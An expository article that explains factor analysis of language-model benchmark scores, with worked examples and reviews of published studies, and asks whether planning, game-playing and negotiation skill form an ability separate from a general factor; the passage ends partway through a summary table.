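# Is Strategic Skill a Separate Ability in Language Models? Factor Analyses of Benchmark Scores

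## Benchmark tables, strategic tasks and the idea of a general factor

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some benchmarks pose mathematics problems, some ask for working computer code, and others use puzzles or card games. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together across models, so a model that does better than others at mathematics usually does better at coding too. Statisticians can summarize much of this pattern with one number per model, an estimate of its overall ability. People often start from such a number when they predict how a model will do on a task it hasn't been tested on.

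Strategic tasks, such as planning many moves ahead, outplaying an opponent and striking a good bargain, look rather different from sitting an exam. Performance on them may still follow a model's overall ability, or it may reflect a separate ability. The methods for finding out come from psychology, where researchers have asked the same question about human minds for more than a century.

### A small score table

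Factor analysis starts from a *score table*, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The invented example below has four models and four tasks. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and the last column gives the share of the available gain that the model won when bargaining over a price.

| Model | Mathematics exam (% correct) | Coding test (% solved) | Sokoban (levels solved out of 10) | Bargaining (% of the gain) |
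|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 2 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 7 | 50 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns move together as one goes from model to model. For columns *x* and *y* the formula is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where the bars mark column averages. In mathematics the four models stand at −30, −10, +10 and +30 from the average, and in coding at −35, −5, +5 and +35. Multiplying the pairs and adding them up gives 2,200. The sums of squares are 2,000 and 2,500, the square root of their product is about 2,236, and so *r* is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. A value of 0 would mean that mathematics scores give no help in a straight-line prediction of coding scores, and a negative value that the better mathematicians tend to be the worse coders. Only the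 differences between models count: adding five points to every coding score would change nothing.

Sokoban correlates with mathematics at 0.96 and with coding at 0.90. Bargaining correlates more weakly, at 0.32 with mathematics, 0.14 with coding and 0.55 with Sokoban. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one column that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Mathematics scores therefore account for about 93 per cent of the variation in Sokoban but only 10 per cent of the variation in bargaining. Four models are far too few for these figures to be reliable. If model D had won 70 per cent of the gain instead of 50, the correlation between bargaining and mathematics would have risen from 0.32 to 0.80.

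Real score tables are larger and often missing many scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 42 per cent of the cells hold a score, because testers drop old benchmarks and don't go back and run new ones on old models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covers 12 tests and 591 models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and excluded most of them, largely because many were near copies of one another.

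### Spearman's schoolboys

The idea that one quantity might underlie many different scores goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who published a paper on "General Intelligence" in 1904. Part of his evidence came from a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. Thirty-three boys heard 48 pairs of tones, which differed by 20 vibrations a second down to one, and wrote down which tone in each pair was higher. Spearman compared the results with the boys' examinations in Classics, French, English and mathematics, and with a ranking of the music pupils by talent.

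All fifteen correlations between these six abilities were positive, ranging from 0.40 between telling tones apart and musical talent to 0.83 between Classics and French. Mathematics correlated with music at 0.51. The sample was tiny by modern standards, and the figures for pitch and music rest on only the 22 boys who took music lessons. Spearman nonetheless argued from this pattern that dissimilar mental activities correlate because all of them are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function".

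Psychologists now call the pattern of all-positive correlations a *positive manifold* and the common quantity a *general factor*, or *g*. The general factor is a single underlying dimension. A task's *loading* is its correlation with that dimension, and all the tasks in a score table load in the same direction. A task with a loading of 0.9 is a good stand-in for the general factor, unlike one with a loading of 0.2.

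Later studies of people have confirmed the positive correlations and estimated the size of the general factor. In the literature that Ilić and Gignac summarise, people's scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance, or differences between people, across all the tests. Most of the older samples were Western, so *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) analysed 97 samples with 52,340 people from 31 countries. The first factor explained 45.9 per cent of the variance on average, but this varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points.

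The share also depends on the method. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a study of volunteers in a large British health project, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 between four mental tests. A factor analysis, which sets aside whatever is specific to each test, attributed 40 per cent of the variance to the general factor. The first principal component, a weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, accounted for 55 per cent on the same tests. Anyone who compares a percentage for language models with the human "40 to 50" therefore has to check which method produced each figure. The review *Genetics and intelligence differences* also gives a figure of about 40 per cent, provided that the tests are diverse and the people cover a good range of ability. A table of language models does not automatically meet either condition.

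Even in people, the general factor leaves at least half of the variance unexplained. Some of the rest is measurement error, some is specific to single tests, and some is shared by *groups* of tests, as Spearman also saw. In the same school, two Latin exams, in translation and grammar, correlated at 0.66, and two French exams, in prose and dictation, correlated at 0.71. The average correlation between a Latin exam and a French exam was only 0.59. Dividing 0.59 by the square root of 0.66 × 0.71 gives 0.86, Spearman's estimate of the correlation between what the Latin exams had in common and what the French exams had in common. Squaring 0.86 gives 74 per cent, and he attributed the other 26 per cent to something specific to each pair. Such a remainder is now called a *group factor*, a dimension that only some of the tasks share and that remains after the general factor is accounted for.

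None of this explains why the scores correlate. The general factor appears in one set of tests after another, and the factors from two different sets agree closely, yet the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* still calls the cause of the correlations a mystery. Language models call for extra caution. People come from a natural population, but Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on the last, using overlapping collections of text and with known benchmarks in mind. Early models do badly across the benchmarks and later ones do well, which by itself raises the correlations. A model's release date therefore plays much the same part as age did in Spearman's data from a village school. Children's pitch discrimination there first correlated with intelligence at −0.25, but the figure rose to +0.41 after he corrected for age and measurement error.

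### Planning, playing and bargaining

*Strategic task* is used here as an umbrella term for three kinds of activity, and their scores measure quite different things.

A *planning task* has a single player, who must think several moves ahead. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes around a cramped grid onto marked squares. Many pushes can't be undone, and one wrong move can make the level unsolvable. The natural score is the number of levels solved. Counting the boxes in place would be misleading, according to *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests language models on six video games, because a box already on a marked square may have to move again before the level is finished. A model also needs a *harness*, which is software that feeds it the state of the game, stores memory and passes on its moves. The Sokoban harness in *lmgame-Bench* turns the picture of the board into text such as "Box at (2,3)".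 Without a harness, more than three quarters of the models often scored zero, and if every model scores zero on a game, those scores can't be correlated with scores on other benchmarks.

In a game against an opponent, the best move depends on what the other player will do. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new two-player card games with betting, so that no model can have memorised them. One of these games uses eight cards. Each player holds three, starts with ten chips and pays three to enter. In the following rounds, the players bet, may risk a chip to peek at one of the other's cards, and draw another card. If either holds a pair, both simultaneously choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff". The score is the chip margin, which is one model's chip gain minus the other's, so winning three chips from the opponent counts as six. The models play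 each deal twice, swapping seats, so that a favourable seat doesn't decide the result.

The researchers then used about 40,000 matches between twelve models to estimate a strength α for each, such that the expected margin between models *i* and *j* is αᵢ − αⱼ. The estimate was +0.64 for GPT-5.4 and −0.14 for DeepSeek-V3.1, so GPT-5.4 should beat DeepSeek-V3.1 by about 0.78 chips a game. Counting wins instead of chips in the same matches reorders the models somewhat (the two rankings correlate at 0.77).

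A *negotiation* differs from these card games in that both sides can gain, or both can end up with nothing. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses the simplest case, in which one buyer and one seller negotiate a price in ordinary language. The buyer has a secret maximum *b* and the seller a secret minimum *s*. If they settle at price *p*, the buyer's share of the gain is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*). With a maximum of 100, a minimum of 60 and a settlement at 70, the buyer takes 30 of the 40 available, or 75 per cent. This share, called the value claimed, is defined only when there is a deal. An agent that loses most of its deals but takes a large share of the rest can therefore have a high average share and still earn little, so the paper also averages each agent's gains over all negotiations, including failed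 ones.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. The agents were scored on how much value they claimed, how much total value the two sides created, what impression they left on their counterparts and how many turns they needed. An agent could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

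Unlike exam marks, chips won and value claimed depend on the opponent's strength. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built on business-school negotiation cases, uses the fact that a live negotiation gets harder as the counterpart gets stronger. Similarly, a model's chip margin would fall if better players joined the tournament, even if its own play stayed the same.

### Two answers

Strategic tasks may load only on the general factor, as exams do. Sokoban, poker-like games and haggling would then measure the same ability as mathematics and coding tests, some with more noise than others. After controlling for the general factor, strategic scores would correlate no more strongly with one another than with scores on a history quiz.

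Strategic tasks may instead share something that the general factor misses. They would then behave like Spearman's Latin exams, and a model that bargained better than expected from its exam scores would also tend to do better than expected at cards and puzzles. Bargaining somewhat fits this pattern in the invented table, since it correlates more with Sokoban than with either exam.

A weak correlation between bargaining and mathematics scores would not be enough to establish this second answer. Bargaining scores could be noisy or depend on some quirk of the scenario, and in either case they would correlate weakly with exam scores without correlating with scores on other strategic tasks. The second answer requires strategic tasks to correlate with one another more than overall ability predicts. The three kinds of strategic task could also differ, with planning closely related to exam performance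 and negotiation only weakly related to it.

The answer matters to anyone who has only ordinary benchmark scores and wants to know how well a model would plan, play or bargain. Exam scores are easy to get, while results from a tournament on the scale of Shadarevian and colleagues' are not, and developers are already trying models out in economic roles such as running a small shop. If the first answer is right, exam scores are enough to predict strategic performance, within the limits set by noise. If the second is right, exam scores will overrate some models and underrate others, but a few strategic tests would correct much of the error, because a result on one would help predict results on the rest. If strategic tasks share little with the exams or with one another, each use needs its own test.

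In a simulated supply chain, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that giving the buyer a more capable model did not necessarily win the buyer more, and that stronger models tended towards balanced deals. This counts against inferring strategic success directly from general capability, but it is limited evidence for a separate strategic ability. The buyer's share also varied with the retail price, from 39.9 per cent at a price of 60 to 52.7 per cent at 120. And a model that splits the gain evenly may be unable to take more or may not be trying to, but the value it claims is the same in both cases.

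## How a general factor is extracted from a table of scores

To find out whether strategic tasks share something that exams don't measure, an analyst has to examine the correlations in a score table. The analyst puts the scores on a common scale, computes the correlation between each pair of benchmarks, looks for a few dimensions that account for the correlations, decides how many to keep and chooses how to describe them. Each step requires judgement, and several of the choices affect whether a strategic cluster appears.

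An invented example shows how. Suppose that a large number of models have taken a mathematics exam and a coding test, played a card game and conducted a negotiation, with these correlations:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Card game | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Card game | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Negotiation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

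The two exams correlate at 0.8, as do the two strategic tasks, but each exam correlates with each strategic task at only 0.6. The table contains a strategic cluster by design, so a good method should find it.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Percentages, chips and shares of a bargain are different units, so analysts usually standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has a variance of 1, so a table with four tasks has a total variance of 4. The correlations between columns do not change.

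Percentages also bunch up near the ends of the scale. Going from 98 to 99 per cent halves a model's errors, but going from 50 to 51 cuts them by only a fiftieth. The *logit* stretches the ends by replacing a proportion *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is 0 at 50 per cent, 2.2 at 90 and 4.6 at 99, so the step from 90 to 99 counts for slightly more than the step from 50 to 90. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. Because guessing earns marks on a multiple-choice test, the analysis used ln((*p* − *c*)/(1 − *p*)), apart from constants that don't affect correlations. Here *c* is the score expected from guessing, 0.25 with four options.

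The logit cannot be applied to a chip margin, which can be negative. Ranks work for any score, but they discard the size of the gaps between models. In the earlier table, models A to D rank in the same order on mathematics, coding and Sokoban, so all three rank correlations are 1, although the ordinary correlations are lower.

Transforming the scores before correlating them can change the result a great deal. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks on 96 configurations of recent models, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. With ordinary correlations, the largest factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance the benchmarks shared. The figure rose to 91.8 per cent after a logit transformation and 94.5 per cent with ranks. In Kearns's data, the logit instead lowered the largest factor's share from 72 to 41 per cent and raised the next largest's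 from 16 to 37 per cent. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and number of factors, so an analyst cannot predict from either one what the logit would do to another table.

### Principal components

If *Z* is the standardised table, with one row for each of *n* models, the correlation matrix is *R* = *Z*ᵀ*Z*/(*n* − 1). The formula needs a complete table. Zhu kept only the 96 of 421 configurations that had all twelve scores, while other analysts fill the gaps with estimates.

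To find the first principal component, the analyst chooses the weights that give the weighted sum of the scores the largest possible variance across models, under the condition that the squared weights add up to 1 (otherwise bigger weights would always give more variance). The solution is a vector *v* for which

$$Rv=\lambda v$$

Such a vector is an *eigenvector* of *R*, and λ is its *eigenvalue*, which equals the variance of the weighted sum. Further components are found in the same way, each with as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones (Jolliffe and Cadima, *Principal component analysis*, 2016).

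In the four-task example, equal weights of 0.5 satisfy the equation. Multiplying any row of the matrix by these weights gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 1.5, which is 3.0 times 0.5, so the eigenvalue is 3.0. Dividing an eigenvalue by the number of tasks gives the component's share of the variance.

| Weights (mathematics, coding, card game, negotiation) | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Size of the loadings |
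|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.0 | 75% | 0.87 on every task |
| 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.6 | 15% | 0.39 on every task |
| 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.32 on the exams |
| 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.32 on the strategic tasks |

The component with an eigenvalue of 0.6 contrasts exams with strategic tasks, so a model scores high on it if it does better at mathematics and coding than at cards and negotiation. The last two components capture differences within each pair.

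A task's *weight* is its entry in *v* and determines how much the task contributes to the component. For standardised scores, a task's *loading*, which is its correlation with the component, equals its weight times the square root of the eigenvalue, here 0.5 × √3 = 0.87. The squared loadings of all the tasks add up to the eigenvalue.

Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, insist on distinguishing the two roles, but the terms vary. *On the analysis of clonogenic survival data*, a paper on how cells respond to radiation, uses "loadings" for the entries of *v* and "rescaled loadings" for the correlations. Confusing them matters most in large tables, where the weights have to be small because their squares add up to 1. *Seven confluence principles*, a chemistry paper, compares 26 ways of assigning electric charges to atoms. One method has a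 weight of only 0.229 on the main component, but with an eigenvalue of 17.158 its loading is 0.949. Someone who mistook 0.229 for a correlation would dismiss a method that correlates very strongly with the component.

The size of the first component mostly reflects the average correlation between tasks, so the 75 per cent in the example doesn't prove that the four tasks measure one ability. Suppose instead that all six correlations were 0.67, the same average as in the example, so that no two tasks had anything special in common. The first eigenvalue would be 1 + 3 × 0.67 = 3.0. The first component would again account for 75 per cent of the variance, and every task would again load 0.87 on it. The two tables differ only in how the remaining quarter of the variance is divided. It splits into 15, 5 and 5 per cent when there is a strategic cluster and into three equal parts when there isn't.

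That quarter greatly affects how much the card game helps predict negotiation scores, even though the first component is the same with or without the cluster. Without the cluster, mathematics and coding scores together account for 53 per cent of the variation in negotiation, and adding the card game raises this to 57 per cent. With the cluster, adding the card game raises it from 40 to 67 per cent.

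### Shared and task-specific variance

Components also mix what tasks share with what is peculiar to each. Even four completely unrelated tasks would yield a first component with 25 per cent of the variance. Factor analysis avoids this by starting from a model of how the scores arise:

$$x=Lf+e$$

Here *x* holds one language model's standardised scores, *f* its positions on a few unobserved factors, *L* the loadings, and *e* whatever is specific to each task, including measurement error. If the factors are uncorrelated with one another and with *e*, and the specific parts are uncorrelated across tasks, then the correlation matrix must be

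$$R=LL^{\top}+U$$

where *U* is a diagonal matrix of task-specific variances. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies this model to language models' benchmark scores. Kearns points out that principal component analysis amounts to the same model without the error term. If an odd answer format trips up some models on one benchmark, the resulting errors end up in the components, whereas factor analysis can assign them to *U*.

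The analyst doesn't know *U* in advance, so a common method, *principal axis factoring*, starts by replacing the 1s on the diagonal of *R* with estimates of how much of each task's variance is shared. The factors extracted from this matrix give better estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing. With two factors in the four-task example, they all reach 0.8. The eigenvalues of the altered matrix are then 2.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, so the four tasks share exactly two dimensions. Zhu used maximum likelihood instead, which picks the *L* and *U* that make the observed scores most probable.

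A single factor can't reproduce the correlations in the example. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. The closest fit gives every task a loading of 0.82, so every predicted correlation is 0.67. That is 0.13 too low within the pairs and 0.07 too high across them.

A general factor plus a group factor for each pair reproduces the matrix exactly. Every task loads 0.77 on the general factor and 0.45 on its own group factor. Two tasks from different pairs correlate at 0.77² ≈ 0.6, and two from the same pair at 0.77² + 0.45² ≈ 0.8. The remaining 0.2 of each task's variance is specific to that task. The general factor explains 60 per cent of the total variance, 15 points less than the first component. Among models of equal general ability, card-game and negotiation scores would still correlate at 0.5.

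Published percentages need the same care, because some are shares of the total variance and others of the common variance. Zhu's first principal component accounts for 79.4 per cent of the total variance. The largest factor accounts for 74.5 per cent of the common variance but about 65 per cent of the total.

### How many factors to keep

The oldest rule in common use keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should account for more variance than a single task. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a factor analysis of AI agents' behavior, avoids this rule because the rule tends to keep too many factors.

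In a small table with a strong general factor, the rule errs in the other direction and keeps too few factors. In the example, it discards the contrast between exams and strategic tasks, which has an eigenvalue of 0.6. For two pairs of tasks, this eigenvalue is 1 + *w* − 2*b*, where *w* is the correlation within the pairs and *b* the correlation across them, so it exceeds 1 only if *w* is more than twice *b*. With a correlation of 0.8 within the pairs, the rule would keep this contrast as a factor only if exams and strategic tasks correlated below 0.4, although more tasks in each group would make the cluster easier to detect.

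When Krakauer applied the rule to five benchmarks and 19 models, only the first component passed. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. The other four eigenvalues added up to 0.5, so no other component could have passed, whatever the benchmarks had in common.

*Parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with one that depends on the size of the table. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of models and tasks, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a component of the real table if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding random ones. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes another version, in which the analyst shuffles each column of the real table, which destroys the correlations. In Zhu's table, the first eigenvalue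 was 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79 and the second was 0.91 against 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

The threshold falls as the number of models grows. For *p* tasks and *n* models, the largest eigenvalue of a random table is roughly (1 + √(*p*/*n*))², or about 1.8 for Zhu's table and 1.14 for Kearns's, which has 4,395 models. Five factors passed in Kearns's analysis. A dominant first factor is not always the only one that passes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten benchmarks and 156 models, and parallel analysis kept a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70 per cent, but up to three factors passed.

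Parallel analysis would also miss the cluster in the four-task example, however many models took the tests. As the number of models grows, the random eigenvalues approach 1, and the example's eigenvalue of 0.6 stays below them. Eigenvalues always add up to the number of tasks, so a strong first component leaves little for the rest. In Zhu's table, 2.47 remained for eleven components, and the second would have needed 64 per cent of that to reach its threshold.

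In *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), Dobriban and Owen call this *shadowing*, because a strong factor hides smaller ones that may be more interesting. In the simulations of *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), shadowing occurred only when the stronger signal was more than four times as strong as the weaker one. It is an obvious risk in tables of benchmark scores, where the first eigenvalue may be ten times the second. Dobriban and Owen's remedy is to remove the strong factor and judge the next one against the variance that is left. In the example, that variance is 1.0, and the contrast between exams and strategic tasks accounts for 0.6 of it, whereas an even split would give it 0.33.

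Another approach looks for groups of tasks directly. In Golino and Epskamp's *Exploratory graph analysis* (2017), the analyst links tasks that remain correlated when all the other tasks are held constant, then searches the network for communities. In the example, holding the other tasks constant lowers the correlation within pairs from 0.8 to 0.67 and the correlation across pairs from 0.6 to 0.11, so the two groups stand out. *An Evaluation of the Replicable Factor Analytic Solutions Algorithm for Variable Selection* compared the two approaches on simulated data with four factors. When the factors were highly correlated, as they are when the general factor is strong, the procedure recovered fewer than three factors with parallel analysis and all four with the network method.

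Analysts can also fit models with different numbers of factors and compare how well each reproduces the correlations. Kearns lists the usual *fit indices* and their conventional cut-offs. The standardised root mean squared residual is a typical gap between observed and reproduced correlations, with values up to 0.10 considered acceptable and up to 0.06 excellent. The one-factor model of the four-task example scores 0.07, which is acceptable even though the model misses the cluster completely. The comparative fit index measures the improvement over a model in which the tasks are unrelated, so higher values are better, and values from 0.90 are acceptable. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) obtained a comparative fit index of only 0.70 with three factors for 27 tasks, which they attribute to having only 29 models.

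Rules for choosing the number of factors can disagree about the same table. On Zhu's data, parallel analysis and the eigenvalue rule kept one factor, but the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, selected four. Zhu also withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. For four benchmarks that simulate paid work, three factors explained 80.8 per cent of the variation in the withheld scores, compared with 77.1 per cent for a plain average of the other benchmarks. This small gain held only for linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Still, the factors that parallel analysis had rejected contained some usable information.

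### Rotation

Settling the number of factors does not settle the loadings. If *Q* is a rotation matrix, so that *QQ*ᵀ is the identity, then

$$(LQ)(LQ)^{\top}=LQQ^{\top}L^{\top}=LL^{\top}$$

The rotated loadings *LQ* therefore give the same correlations as *L*, and no amount of data can show which is right. Analysts usually pick a version that is easy to interpret, ideally one in which each task loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others. *Varimax* rotation does this while keeping the factors uncorrelated, and *oblimin* lets them correlate. In the example, the following descriptions all reproduce the correlation matrix exactly, with the same specific variance of 0.2 for every task.

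| Description | Loadings of mathematics and coding | Loadings of card game and negotiation | Largest factor's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, unrotated | 0.84 and 0.32 | 0.84 and −0.32 | 70% |
| Two uncorrelated factors (varimax) | 0.82 and 0.37 | 0.37 and 0.82 | 40% |
| Two factors correlated at 0.75 | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | The factors overlap |
| One general factor and two group factors | 0.77 general, 0.45 exam | 0.77 general, 0.45 strategic | 60% |

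The card game and the negotiation cluster together in every row, so their grouping doesn't depend on the rotation, but the size of the general factor does. Varimax makes the general factor disappear by dividing it between two factors of equal size, which is why Zhu rejected uncorrelated factors for data with a strong general factor. After adjustment for the models' release dates, two pairs of Zhu's factors correlated at 0.67 and 0.72. The choice of rotation matters less when factors are less correlated. Burnell and colleagues found factor correlations between 0.22 and 0.51 and report very similar results from oblimin and varimax.

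When factors are correlated, a task's loadings behave like regression weights rather than correlations. Each loading gives the task's relation to one factor with the other factors held constant, and it can exceed 1. In Zhu's date-adjusted analysis, Terminal-Bench v2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, has a loading of 1.01. A task can also have a loading of zero on a factor and still correlate with it. In the example, mathematics has a loading of 0 on the strategic factor but correlates with it at 0.89 × 0.75 = 0.67.

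### A general factor plus group factors

The last row of the table is a *bifactor* model. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* defines it as a model in which every task loads on the general factor and on one group factor, and the group factors are uncorrelated with the general factor. The loadings on the strategic group factor are therefore direct evidence on whether strategic skill is a separate ability.

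The model can be derived from two correlated factors. If the exam factor and the strategic factor correlate at 0.75, a general factor that loads √0.75 = 0.87 on each of them accounts for the correlation. Each task loads 0.89 on its own factor, so its loading on the general factor is 0.89 × 0.87 = 0.77. The general factor leaves a quarter of each factor's variance unexplained, which gives group loadings of 0.89 × √0.25 = 0.45. This procedure, which psychologists call the Schmid–Leiman transformation, expresses the same solution in different terms, so it can't improve the fit. In *Decentering, Acceptance, and Non-Attachment*, a study of questionnaires about people's relation to their own thoughts, the transformed version fitted exactly as well as the original three factors, while a freely estimated bifactor model fitted better.

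In a closely related *higher-order* model, the general factor influences the tasks only through the group factors. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that the bifactor model fit better in more than 90 per cent of comparisons on mental test batteries. Part of that advantage is expected because the bifactor model has more free loadings to fit to the data.

Some expected group factors don't appear. In the study that first applied a bifactor model, the psychologists Holzinger and Swineford gave 24 tests to 301 children. According to *Model Specification Searches in Structural Equation Modeling Using Bee Swarm Optimization*, the tests came from five areas of ability, but the data supported a general factor and only four group factors, with none for the mathematical tests. Ilić and Gignac had a similar result with language models. According to Kearns, they couldn't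 get an acceptable fit with separate abilities modelled on human ones, and settled on a general factor plus one group factor that combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

When a group has two tasks, the data determine only the product of their group loadings. In the example, that product is about 0.2, which could come from loadings of 0.45 and 0.45 or of 0.4 and 0.5, so the equal loadings in the table are an assumption. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* discusses this kind of problem and offers an alternative that drops one group factor. The tasks without a group factor then define the general factor.

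If the exams serve that role in the example, the "general" factor becomes what mathematics and coding have in common. The card game and the negotiation each load 0.67 on it and 0.59 on a strategic factor. The fit is still perfect, but the strategic factor now accounts for 35 per cent of the variance in the card game instead of 20 per cent. The 20 per cent is what the strategic tasks share beyond what all four tasks share, while the 35 per cent is what they share beyond what exam ability predicts. The 35 per cent is more relevant to someone who has only exam scores.

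## One factor or several in general-purpose benchmarks

Researchers who have applied these methods to ordinary benchmark scores have kept between one and five factors. They agree that a large general factor exists but not on how much other structure there is. Part of the disagreement comes from the methods, which anyone looking for a strategic factor would also have to use.

### From three factors to one

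Burnell and colleagues took their scores from HELM, a large collection of language tests. They kept 27 of its 34 tasks, dropping those with many missing scores or no clear link to a mental ability. They kept 29 models, released between 2020 and early 2023, which ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56.

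The Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, pointed to three factors. Summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage loaded on a comprehension factor. Arithmetic word problems, pattern puzzles and questions that test for social bias loaded on a reasoning factor. Predicting the next word of a text or tweet loaded on a language modelling factor. The paper reports that comprehension explained 33 per cent of the variance, language modelling 31 and reasoning 17, for a total of 82 per cent after rounding. It has probably swapped the last two figures, because its squared loadings give about 15 per cent for language modelling and 27 for reasoning. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, also gave three factors and grouped the tasks in much the same way.

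Three models largely define two of these factors. All three are InstructGPT models, which are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. On the reasoning factor, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, two large InstructGPT models score 3.58 and 3.11, and no other model scores above 1.04. Based on the squares of the published scores, these two models account for 78 per cent of the variance on the factor. The smallest InstructGPT model scores −4.00 on language modelling and accounts for 56 per cent of the variance there. Scores on arithmetic and the social-bias questions correlate at 0.97 in this sample. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the bias questions require reasoning on the spot instead of stored knowledge. Another possibility is that both scores rose in the same two models because OpenAI had trained them in the same way.

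The factor correlations mentioned earlier are 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. If a single general factor produced these correlations, it would load 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling. It would leave about three quarters of the variance in reasoning and about four fifths of the variance in language modelling unexplained. These are rough estimates, since the 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

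Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. They expected four group factors from a leading theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the four-factor model failed because its estimates of the variance unique to two of the factors were negative, which is impossible.

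Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. Its Tucker–Lewis index, a relative of the comparative fit index that penalises extra parameters, was 0.814, below the 0.95 that counts as acceptable. A model with two correlated factors reached only 0.870. A bifactor model reached 0.977 after Ilić and Gignac allowed three pairs of closely related tests to share variance that the factors don't explain. All twelve tests load on the general factor, at between 0.64 and 0.96, and it explains 65.6 per cent of the total variance (the squared loadings sum to 7.87 across the twelve tests). The knowledge and reading tests also load on a group factor, at 0.50 on average. Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability" because it may reflect achievement more than intelligence.

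The choice of tests made other group factors hard to find. Nine of the twelve scores came from parts of one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to algebra. Three of the mathematics scores drew on the same set of elementary questions. The three knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost indistinguishable.

Some papers cite Ilić for a general factor that explains 85 per cent of the variance. That figure comes from an early version of the study, *Unveiling the general intelligence factor in language models*, which Ilić published alone in 2023. That version used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, and from GLUE, an older set of language tests. The later version instead used twelve tests chosen to represent four abilities, and its figure of 66 per cent excludes the variance that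 the group factor explains. The drop from 85 to 66 per cent therefore reflects changes in tests and method, and doesn't show that models became less alike.

Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) also found a single factor in Danish benchmarks. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, they tested 83 models on eight tasks, including answering questions from the Danish citizenship test, summarising news and labelling angry tweets. One principal component explained 75 per cent of the variance, and parallel analysis kept one factor. The citizenship test and a translated common-sense test contributed most to it.

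The same paper also reports a factor analysis in which the first factor explains 93 per cent of the variance (95 per cent in the abstract). This must be a share of the common variance, since the first two factors' shares, 93 and 7 per cent, add up to 100.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed more recent scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. A single factor also explained 75 per cent of the variance in these scores, and every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76.

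### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tasks | How the number of factors was chosen | Factors | Largest reported share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 33%, after rotation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of competing models | 1 general, 1 group | 66% |
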